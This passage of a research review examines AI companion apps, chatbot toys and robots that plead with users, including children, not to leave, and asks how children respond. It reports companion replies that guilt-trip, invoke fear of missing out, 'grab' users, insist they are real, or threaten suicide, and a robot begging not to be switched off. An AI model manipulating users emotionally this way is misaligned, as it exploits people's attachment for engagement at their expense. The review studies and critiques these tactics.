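The child at bedtime hears every word of Toy B's plea. Experiments show that adults sometimes give in to such a plea even when they know it comes from a machine. The best evidence comes from a laboratory robot and companion apps. Tests of toys have recorded what some toys say when a tester tries to leave, but not how children respond.

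### A robot that asked to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 adults, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with the robot NAO. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

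When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points. People who switched off the objecting robot hesitated for 10 seconds on average, while those who switched off the silent one hesitated for 4.7 seconds.

Beforehand, the robot had joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others, but this made no significant difference to how many left it on. Among people who heard the plea, those whose robot had kept to the task took longer to switch it off (14.4 seconds) than those whose robot had been friendly (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suggest this was because the emotional outburst clashed with their impression of a task-focused machine.

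Some of the 13 people who left the robot on wrote that they felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its will, but others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong. Leaving it on also had no downside for them, whereas a child who gives in to a toy at bedtime loses sleep.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye before they leave a companion app, which lets the app detect that moment and time an emotional appeal to it. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors searched stored conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. They found goodbyes in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two more recent datasets. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest.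 Users who say goodbye are therefore often the ones who were most absorbed in the conversation.

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. None of the 1,200 goodbyes came from a real user trying to leave, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

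Two of the paper's authors judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be emotionally manipulative, as well as 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for these five apps (374 replies out of 1,000). Flourish, a sixth app, had no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

The paper sorts the 374 replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

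| Tactic | Example or description | Share of the 374 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going", after the character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
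| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The two judges almost always agreed, but they had devised the categories themselves. The largest category, premature exit, is the most debatable, because a friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. Even if premature-exit replies counted only when they also used another tactic, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still qualify.

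Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. It gave no such reply in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. The researchers had predicted this result, because Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. But one app isn't enough to show that this purpose explains the result. Chai's low rate is surprising, because Chai's researchers reported in 2023 that they had made conversations longer. A company may have other ways to prolong a conversation.

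The audit doesn't establish what caused the replies. A plea can result from training, the company's instructions or, on Character.AI, the description a user wrote for the character. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship.

### Whether the appeals keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with American adults to find out whether the replies work. The participant total in the abstract is 3,300, but the three final samples add up to 3,458.

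In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In the last experiment, 1,137 other people only read a short exchange from an imaginary app. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how likely they would be to stop using it and whether its maker deserved to be sued. The table combines the two sets of averages.

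| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Maker deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |

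All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The paper's best-known result, that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" tactic. They sent 3.60 messages per person, compared with 0.23 after a neutral reply, an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" tactic also increased the time spent by 82 seconds.

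Much of this extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person wrote at least once more. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the person answered politely. One person told the character Jessie to try again "after 8:00 pm EST", although Jessie had just grabbed them by the arm. A company that counted only messages would count these replies as engagement.

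Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits with people sending a short, sharp answer and then leaving. Curiosity explained part of the increase when Jessie had "one more thing" to say. People rated these feelings only after the conversation ended, so what happened later may have affected their memory of how they felt at the goodbye.

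The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. "One more thing" worked equally well after both. People who received it were more curious than those who got a neutral reply, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the neutral group did.

These experiments are good evidence that the wording of a reply can delay someone's exit, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. The participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, and they were being paid for their time. Some may have stayed because they thought answering a question from Jessie was part of the task.

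### What the appeals cost the company

Begging and grabbing carry a commercial risk, because people who read either kind of reply were much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. Participants in the first experiment had already complained on Reddit that Jessie was "clingy" and "possessive". One compared it to a former partner who had threatened suicide.

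People rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or to want the company punished. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore among the safest for the company. Customers' disapproval may discourage companies from using the cruder pleas, but it gives them little reason to drop this one. However, people were reacting to a single message in an imaginary app, and a customer who heard "one more thing" every night might become less tolerant.

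### Appeals within a long relationship

Some people keep an AI companion for a year or more. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been between 18 and 25 when they began a romantic relationship with an AI. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chat logs.

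Companions in these relationships made emotional appeals during ordinary conversation, not only when users said goodbye. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore she did. Another user, who had decided to delete Replika, said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

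In the most extreme case, a Character.AI character told a woman who wanted to end their relationship, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." A user had based the character on a mentally ill man from a book, which may explain the threat better than any decision by the company, but the company's service still delivered it. The woman said the threat left her scared to try an AI relationship again.

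Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. They divide what they found into three groups:

- Some behaviour manufactures intimacy, for example when a companion proposes marriage or insists that it is real.
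- Some fosters dependence, for example by claiming to need care or by ending nearly every message with a question.
- Some violates the user's boundaries, with jealousy, unwanted sexual advances or invented quarrels.

One of their cases shows how an appeal can lead to a payment. A woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after an argument, and she had to win him back. Doing so quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

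The category covers much more than farewells but is harder to apply. A companion that remembers a birthday appeals to the same impulse as one that begs for love, and many users are glad to have their birthday remembered. The definition therefore depends on whose interests the behaviour serves, and researchers often can't tell that from a chat log alone. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", but their evidence doesn't show why the companions said what they did.

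Guilt had no effect in the Harvard experiments, and the researchers had doubted that it would after such a short acquaintance. Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed did feel responsible for their companion, so guilt may become more important as a relationship continues. They interviewed 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, so the study can't show how common this feeling is.

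### What toys say when a tester leaves

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's tests of AI toys that year. The team bought four toys, but one couldn't stay connected to the internet. The others were Miko 3; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy.

Miko 3 came closest to Toy B. When a tester asked how it would feel if they left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away." The question invited that answer, but the toy also discouraged testers from leaving when they hadn't asked about its feelings. When a tester said "I need to leave you now", it replied, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you," and added that it would be there when they came back. When asked "Can I go now?", it made a scared face, put its hands to its face and rocked back and forth, then suggested another activity.

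When a tester said they wanted to play with their friends, Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG's team found this perhaps the most disconcerting response, but couldn't tell whether the maker intended it. The video could easily have been a mistake, since Common Sense Media's testers later saw a Miko 3 treat an ordinary remark as a request for a song.

Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye, but another of its replies was "Oh, no. Bummer. How about we do something fun together instead?" Kumma let the tester go, saying "That's ok" and that it was there to talk. Yet Kumma had by far the worst record on sexual content, while Grok and Miko 3 usually deflected such questions, so filters that stop a toy from discussing adult topics evidently don't stop it from pleading with users to stay.

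All three toys presented themselves as friends. Kumma called itself "your best AI friend" in its opening line, Grok introduced itself as "your cheeky rocket buddy", and Miko 3's box contained a card addressed "Dear best buddy".

Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 again for its January 2026 assessment, along with Grem and Bondu. When a tester suggested they might be spending too much time with Bondu, it replied, "I'm real as your friend." On an account set to age 6, Bondu sent several messages in a row to regain the attention of a tester who was ignoring it. Miko 3 said of its chats with a tester, "They make me so happy." It agreed to talk all night, and when the tester confessed to a crush, it said it wished it could hold hands. The reviewers found no safeguards against attachment or dependence in any of the toys.

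"I'm real as your friend" is more troubling than "I'll be sad". A parent might use a disclosure to correct a child's belief that a toy has feelings, and the first reply contradicts that disclosure just when someone has raised a doubt.

Common Sense Media also judged 27% of the toys' replies inappropriate for children, but this isn't a rate of emotional appeals because it covers drugs, self-harm, risky advice and other matters. Neither organisation counted how often a toy pleaded. Murray and colleagues call their quotations "simply a sample" and note that the toys gave different answers to the same question. A quotation shows that a toy can say something, but not how often it does. The app audit could give a rate because it repeated the test 200 times on each app.

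The testers were also adults posing as children, and they chose prompts that might expose a problem. A six-year-old is unlikely to ask a toy how it will feel if she leaves, though she may well say she has to go to bed. The two organisations got only five toys to work between them. The Cambridge researchers watched children use Gabbo, but neither organisation did this with its toys. No test has measured whether a toy's plea makes a child play longer.

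PIRG's later reports have attracted attention mainly for other findings. The March 2026 report was about which AI models the toys use. Daily Voice's account of the November 2026 edition covers explicit answers, dangerous objects and privacy, but not goodbyes.

### How the makers responded

Companies have mostly answered the complaints about unsafe content. Before the 2025 report was published, OpenAI pointed PIRG to policies that require its business customers to "keep minors safe", and said it monitored its services for violations. A day after publication, it suspended FoloToy, which temporarily stopped selling Kumma, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bear was back on sale by December 2025 and no longer explained how to light matches. In PIRG's 2026 tests, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

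Newser's *AI Toys Are Unsafe for Kids, Advocacy Groups Say* reports that Curio said it had "meticulously designed" guardrails to protect children. Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny, promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after PIRG's tests in December 2025, but the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. Amazon and eBay responded to a letter from more than 155 child-safety groups and experts in November 2026 by saying they follow the law and care about safety. Amazon began removing toys about a week later.

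The Toy Association, the American toy industry's trade group, told Murray and colleagues that toys from reputable brands and retailers offer more assurance of meeting strict US safety standards. Those standards deal with hazards such as lead, small parts and sharp edges, so a toy could meet them all and still tell a child that it will be sad.

None of these replies explains why a toy objected when a tester tried to leave, or promises that it will stop. Kumma's improvement suggests that a maker could change this behavior. FoloToy changed how the bear answered questions about matches within about a month of the report, and a toy's response to "I have to go now" shouldn't be much harder to change.

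## How children understand and respond to machine emotions

A toy's plea could influence a child because she believes the toy is sad, or because a sad voice affects her whatever she believes. Researchers have mostly studied belief, by interviewing children after they meet a robot. Fewer have measured what children do when a robot displays emotion, and very few have followed the same children for more than a few weeks.

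### What children believe about robots

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes a staged scene much like Toy B's bedtime. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled robot with a head and two arms. It told them about coral, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet because nobody needed it any more. The robot objected that this was unfair and hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout. The researchers then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

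| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| I would need to comfort Robovie if it said "I'm sad" | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

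With 30 children in each group, one child's answer changes a percentage by about three points, so the differences between the 9- and 12-year-olds could easily be due to chance. The 15-year-olds were reliably more sceptical than the younger children on combined scores for mental, social and moral qualities.

Children gave the robot Robovie some moral standing, meaning it could be wronged for its own sake, but less than they gave a person. All of them thought it was fine to put a broom in the closet, while 98% thought it was wrong to put a person there and 54% thought it was wrong to put Robovie there. Most (88%) agreed with Robovie that it was unfair to cut its turn short. But only 14% thought a person couldn't own Robovie, and only 11% thought a person couldn't sell it. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% wouldn't say yes or no, and one child called it "half living,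 half not".

Almost none of the children said anything while the experimenter was putting Robovie away, although more than half later said that doing so was wrong. An adult was in charge, and the children had known the robot for 15 minutes. Children's interview answers are therefore a poor guide to how they will act when a toy pleads.

Every child in the study heard Robovie plead, so the interviews can't show how much the plea contributed to their beliefs. It may have contributed a lot, since 8- and 9-year-olds were much less likely to think the robot NAO had emotions if they had heard an adult explain what it lacked. The study also predates today's chatbots. In 2012 a robot needed a hidden human to converse so fluently, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. Children who have grown up with talking software may be harder to impress, or more used to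 treating it as company.

Kahn and colleagues cite two earlier studies of younger children. In one, 4- and 5-year-olds rarely thought that a robot dog had biological properties, but thought it had psychological ones and could perceive things. A small child can evidently know that a robot is not an animal and still think it has a mind. In the other study, 5-year-olds said that people have brains but robots, computers and dolls don't, while 7- and 11-year-olds thought a robot had a brain of some kind.

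### Belief or pretence?

A child who says that a robot is sad may only be playing along, as Coeckelbergh's comparison with films suggests. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the children kept to their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them, and behaved socially towards the robot. For example, 94% hugged it when it asked.

More direct evidence comes from Rachel Severson's doctoral research, which Kahn and colleagues describe. Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. Their answers showed that they were pretending when they talked about a stuffed dog, but not when they talked about Pleo.

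Preschoolers' answers are harder to interpret. In an earlier experiment, 80 children aged roughly 3 to 6 played with Sony's robot dog Aibo and with a stuffed dog, and reasoned about the two in similar ways. If a child says that a stuffed dog can feel, she is probably pretending, so the same answer about Aibo is weak evidence that she believes it. But the children treated the two dogs differently. They were warier of Aibo and tried more often to get a response from it. They were rougher with the stuffed dog, and more often made it move or gave it a voice.

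Pretence is a reasonable explanation for some of what preschoolers say, but a less convincing one for school-age children and for toys that act on their own. A child may also move back and forth between belief and pretence during one game, so asking her afterwards which it was may not produce a reliable answer.

### When children recognise persuasion

A child also has to realise that somebody wants something from her to see through a plea. Most of what psychologists know about this comes from research on television advertising. Children younger than about 4 or 5 don't consistently distinguish advertisements from programmes. In 2004 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that children under about 7 or 8 generally don't recognise that advertisers are trying to persuade them, and tend to accept the claims in advertisements. Older children often have this knowledge but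 don't use it unless reminded.

A toy's plea to keep playing is probably harder to recognise as persuasion than a commercial. A commercial interrupts the programme and names a product, so a child can learn to spot it. The plea comes in the middle of a conversation with a supposed friend, and nobody mentions the company that gains from a longer game. Seven or eight is therefore probably the earliest age at which many children might see through such a plea. No published study appears to have asked children what they think a toy or its maker wants when the toy tells them not to go.

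Together, these findings suggest that the problems differ by age. A five-year-old can know that her toy isn't an animal and still think it will be sad. She is unlikely to work out that a company benefits if she stays. A short explanation may not help much, since in the study by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, descriptions of a robot's mental capacities began to affect children's judgements only between the ages of 7 and 8.

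A nine-year-old can understand that companies want customers to use their products. But two-thirds of the nine-year-olds who met the robot Robovie thought it had feelings, so a child that age might understand the company's motive and still feel that she was abandoning a friend.

Most of the 15-year-olds didn't attribute feelings to Robovie, yet 60% said it could be their friend. Teenagers, like adults, can be drawn to a companion without believing anything false about it. The argument from deception is therefore weaker for this age group, and the main concern is whether the companion exploits their loneliness or their wish to be kind.

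### How robots influence what children do

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants looked at a line on a screen and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. The task was easy, but some participants answered after hearing three others, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials.

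Sixty adults did the test either alone, with three people secretly working for the researchers, or with three NAO robots. The people lowered the adults' accuracy, but the robots didn't. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a British primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. On trials where the robots answered wrongly, the children with them were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 87% for the children who were alone. When the robots answered correctly, their presence made no significant difference, so they weren't simply distracting the children.

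On those 12 trials, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Two of the three lines were wrong each time, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. If random mistakes split evenly, the 26% that didn't match imply another 26% that matched by chance, leaving 48% due to conformity. The robots therefore caused roughly half of the children's mistakes, or errors on about 12% of these trials, which agrees with the drop in accuracy.

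The experiment is good evidence that robots can put pressure on children of this age, but the robots didn't express any emotion. The children faced three robots at once, and may have gone along with them because an adult had presented the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues didn't test how children responded when other children gave wrong answers, so it's unknown whether the robots had more or less influence than classmates would have. The contrast with adults may not hold for every robot or task, since later researchers have reported that adults conformed to a robot too.

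A single talking doll can also influence children. In 2018, Randi Williams and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested one with children of about 4 to 10. The doll persuaded many of them to change their minds about whether a misdeed was wrong, but generally failed to persuade them to disobey an instruction. If this holds at home, a toy may have less influence over a child whose parent has just told her to go to sleep than over one who is deciding for herself when to stop playing.

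#### A sad face and a necklace

A pilot experiment in Paris tested whether a robot's emotional expressions affect children's choices. Twenty-two children aged 6 to 11 designed a bead necklace with QTrobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. The child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which didn't speak but expressed happiness or sadness with its face, its body or both. The child could then keep the bead or pick another. Each child did this 12 times.

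Children usually kept the bead when the robot looked happy and replaced it when the robot looked sad. Based on a statistical model, a typical child was estimated to follow the robot's expression about 97% of the time. Whether the robot used its face, its body or both made no significant difference.

The happy trials are weak evidence of influence, because a child who has just chosen a bead would probably keep it anyway. The sad trials are more informative, since the children gave up a bead they had chosen. But they had agreed to design the necklace together with the robot, and its expression was the only feedback they got, so they may have treated a sad face simply as a signal to try another bead. The experiment had no neutral expression and no interviews about motives, so it can't show whether the children acted out of sympathy, cooperation or a wish to do the task properly.

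#### Fear, stress and a request for help

*Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the expression of feeling from the appeal to the child, which Toy B combines. One hundred children aged 6 to 10 in the Chicago area played a gold-mining game on a tablet with Misty, a small robot controlled by a language model. Four times during the game, the robot reported a problem, such as a disconnected camera. With some children it described the problem neutrally, and with others it also said it felt scared or stressed, with a matching face and voice. It then either asked the child for help or said it would decide for itself. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of the four combinations.

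Afterwards the children rated how close they felt to the robot, from 0 to 3.

| | Robot decided for itself | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| **Scared or stressed** | 2.06 | 2.56 |

Expressing emotion did not by itself make children feel closer to the robot. They gave the lowest rating to the robot that said it was scared and then carried on alone, which Flanagan and colleagues compare to a person who constantly complains but never asks for support. Children gave a significantly higher rating to the robot that also said it was scared but asked for help. No other difference in the table is reliable.

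Children were also keener to play again with the emotional robot that asked for help (2.60 out of 3) than with the emotional robot that didn't (1.92) or the neutral robot that did (2.04). This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Toy B's purpose. Toy B says it will be sad and gives the child an obvious way to help by staying. The result suggests this combination could be more effective than sadness without an appeal.

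Children's behavior varied less than what they said. Nearly all the children whom the robot asked for help gave it at least one hint about the game, whether or not it sounded frightened. About half of the children with the emotional robot also tried to calm it, for example by telling it to take a deep breath, compared with a quarter of those with the neutral robot. This difference could be due to chance. At the end, the robot asked every child to fetch its charging pad, and neither its emotions nor its earlier requests affected whether they did. The researchers tested many outcomes, and two of the positive results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.040 and p = 0.045), so those two results need to be replicated.

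Children's trust, by contrast, was higher when the robot had asked for help (2.72 against 2.43), and emotional language made no reliable difference to it. Every robot in the study admitted its problems, so the extra trust came from the request itself. A designer who wants a child to trust a teaching robot could therefore have it ask the child for help when it can't see the board, without having it claim to be scared.

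The study lasted one session, and 65 of the 100 children had a parent or other main carer with a postgraduate degree. The children still felt closer to a human friend than to the robot, which Flanagan and colleagues take as a sign that the attachment wasn't excessive. But any other result would be surprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar robot, so this is little reassurance about a toy that a child owns and takes to bed.

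### Attachment to toys and robots

Only one research project has systematically observed children under six with a toy that uses a language model. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published its first report in March 2026, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). They filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, Curio's plush toy, and then interviewed each child and a parent while the child drew. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children who hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, and one who suggested a game of hide-and-seek.

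The toy Gabbo responded poorly when children treated it as a friend. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". A three-year-old told it "I'm sad", but it misheard and answered that it was "a happy little bot" and that they should keep the fun going. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

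These replies have the opposite problem from Toy B's plea. A filter that stops a toy from talking about love can leave a child feeling rejected, and a toy programmed to be cheerful can ignore the child's distress. Goodacre worries that small children may take their feelings to the toy instead of to an adult and get no comfort from either. The Childhood Trust, a charity that supported the research, says the report recommends that regulators limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children.

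Goodacre also cautions that the hugs and declarations of love may simply reflect a vivid imagination. Children kiss ordinary teddy bears too, and the study didn't compare the toy with one. The researchers kept the study small so that they could examine the play in detail, and recruited families in disadvantaged areas. The study is good evidence that these exchanges happen, but it can't show how common they are or whether a child remains attached to the toy a month later.

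Longer classroom studies give some idea of how children's attachment to robots develops. In 2007 Fumihide Tanaka and colleagues reported on QRIO, a small humanoid robot that spent 45 sessions over about five months with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. The children's interaction with QRIO improved over the first 27 sessions, deteriorated over the next 15, when the researchers limited the robot to predictable behaviour, and recovered when they restored its full range of behaviour. Over time the toddlers came to touch QRIO more like another child than like a toy.

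QRIO's attraction thus depended on its responses, and children tire of many robots once they have seen everything the robots can do. A language model can keep producing new replies, so children may not tire of it in this way. It may also get better at holding a child's interest without becoming a better friend. Nobody has published a comparable five-month study of an AI toy.

Early experiments often relied on a person to make a robot responsive. MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends* describes a researcher who hid in the kitchenette of a Boston preschool in 2013 and spoke in a raised pitch through a fluffy robot called Mox to a class of 17 children. Because the researcher decided what Mox would say next, a child's good relationship with Mox is weak evidence that the child would have one with a toy that runs by itself.

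### When the company closes

Moxie was a talking robot that Embodied sold as a companion that could help children aged about 5 to 10 practise social skills. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Families learned that the robot, which had cost $799, would soon stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news, and Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain it. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home.

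The videos show that some children were very upset, but parents are more likely to film and share a tearful reaction than a mild one. No one appears to have followed these children to find out how long their grief lasted. A child can also mourn a pet or a lost teddy without having depended on it in an unhealthy way, so grief doesn't by itself show emotional dependence. Moxie is unusual because a business failure could end the relationship in every home at about the same time. An owner who stops paying for LOVOT faces a similar loss but has some say in when it happens.

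### Young people's use of AI companions

Surveys have covered far more people than any experiment, though most respondents are teenagers or young adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The 33% can include people who treated a general chatbot as a companion, as well as users of apps such as Replika.

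Few young people with AI companions seem to have replaced their friends. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, and in most countries they were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Nearly half of Australians with an AI friend called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar level of use in a survey covering 11 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said they would find it easier to open up to the AI than to some friends or family members. That could be because the AI is a good listener or because they lack good listeners at home, and the figure doesn't show which.

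#### Why a link with loneliness doesn't show cause

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This has at least three possible explanations. AI companionship may make people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion. Or something else, such as trouble at home, may lead to both.

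The second explanation can easily produce such a link. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that AI has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely teenagers use an AI companion, as do 26% of the others. That makes 150 lonely users and 182 who aren't lonely, so 45% of users are lonely. Among the 668 teenagers who don't use one, 150 are lonely, or 22%. Users are therefore twice as likely to be lonely as non-users.

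Gallup's researchers say their findings can't determine which explanation is right. The third explanation is also plausible. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports on international research that linked young people's wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits.

An experiment can separate these explanations by deciding at random who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the comparison group and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Because the groups were assigned at random, earlier loneliness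 can't explain the difference.

Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they described their feelings or led them to make more effort to see people. Also, 84% said they used AI most often for productivity, so most weren't using it mainly for company. Zhao and colleagues found that people without AI asked other people for help instead. A child whose toy answers all her questions might likewise ask her parents fewer of them, even if the toy never claims to be her friend.

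The same design could work for AI toys. Researchers could ask families who already own one to put it away for two weeks, randomly choosing which families do so first. This would avoid the ethical objection to giving children robots for company, because the experiment would only take a toy away temporarily.

### Benefits for children

Robots can help children learn. In 2018, Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers behind the conformity experiment, and colleagues reviewed studies of robots in education. On average, the robots improved what learners knew or could do by 0.7 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a learner taught with a robot would do better than one from the comparison group about 69% of the time. Most of the lessons were short and narrow, such as learning a set of words, so this isn't evidence that a talking toy at home improves a child's education. Most of the parents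 and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help with communication skills, but the researchers didn't measure whether Gabbo did.

Robots can also comfort children in hospital. In a 2019 study by Deirdre Logan and colleagues, 54 children aged 3 to 10 in a children's hospital spent time with a robotic teddy bear, the same character on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear. Children with the robot reported more positive feelings and played more joyfully than those with the plush bear. Here too, an operator controlled the robot. The study covered a brief visit rather than a continuing relationship, but even a brief improvement is valuable to a frightened child in hospital.

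Some autistic children may find a robot easier to practise with than a person, because it is patient and predictable. In a 2018 study, Brian Scassellati and colleagues put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. The robot led daily half-hour sessions of social games with the child and a carer. Afterwards the children were better at joint attention (focusing on the same thing as someone else) with other people, even when the robot wasn't there. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and half an hour of games with a carer every day might have helped without a robot.

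A robot can provide these benefits without objecting when a child leaves. The hospital robot and the autism robot each had a limited task and an adult nearby, and the children stopped when the session ended. A rule against pleas to stay would preserve these benefits, but a ban on all emotional expression might not, because a cheerful voice or a sympathetic face could be part of why such robots help.

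### What is shown, suggested and untested

In the table, "shown" means a controlled experiment or several consistent studies support the claim for the ages given. "Suggested" means the evidence is small, indirect or open to another explanation.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Many children aged 8 to 12 think that a robot can have feelings | Shown | Interviews about Robovie and ratings of NAO |
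| Robots can help children with narrow learning tasks | Shown | Review of many, mostly short, studies |
| Children aged 7 to 9 sometimes copy a group of robots' wrong answers | Shown, in one experiment | 43 children; the robots expressed no emotion |
| A robot's sad expression leads children to change a choice | Suggested | 22 children, with no neutral expression for comparison |
| An emotional request for help makes children feel closer to a robot and want to play again | Suggested | 100 children in a single session |
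| Children under six become attached to AI toys | Suggested | 14 children, with no ordinary toy for comparison |
| AI companions make young people lonelier | Unresolved | Surveys show a link but can't show its cause |
| Children recognise a toy's plea as serving its maker | Untested | Research on advertising gives only a rough guide to age |
| A toy's plea makes a child play longer | Untested | Existing experiments on pleas to stay used adults |
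| A toy's voice can influence a child through changes she doesn't notice | Untested | Voice experiments used adults, over single sessions |
| Months or years with an emotional toy affect friendship, empathy or dependence | Untested | No long-term study of AI toys with a comparison group |

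## European Union rules on manipulation

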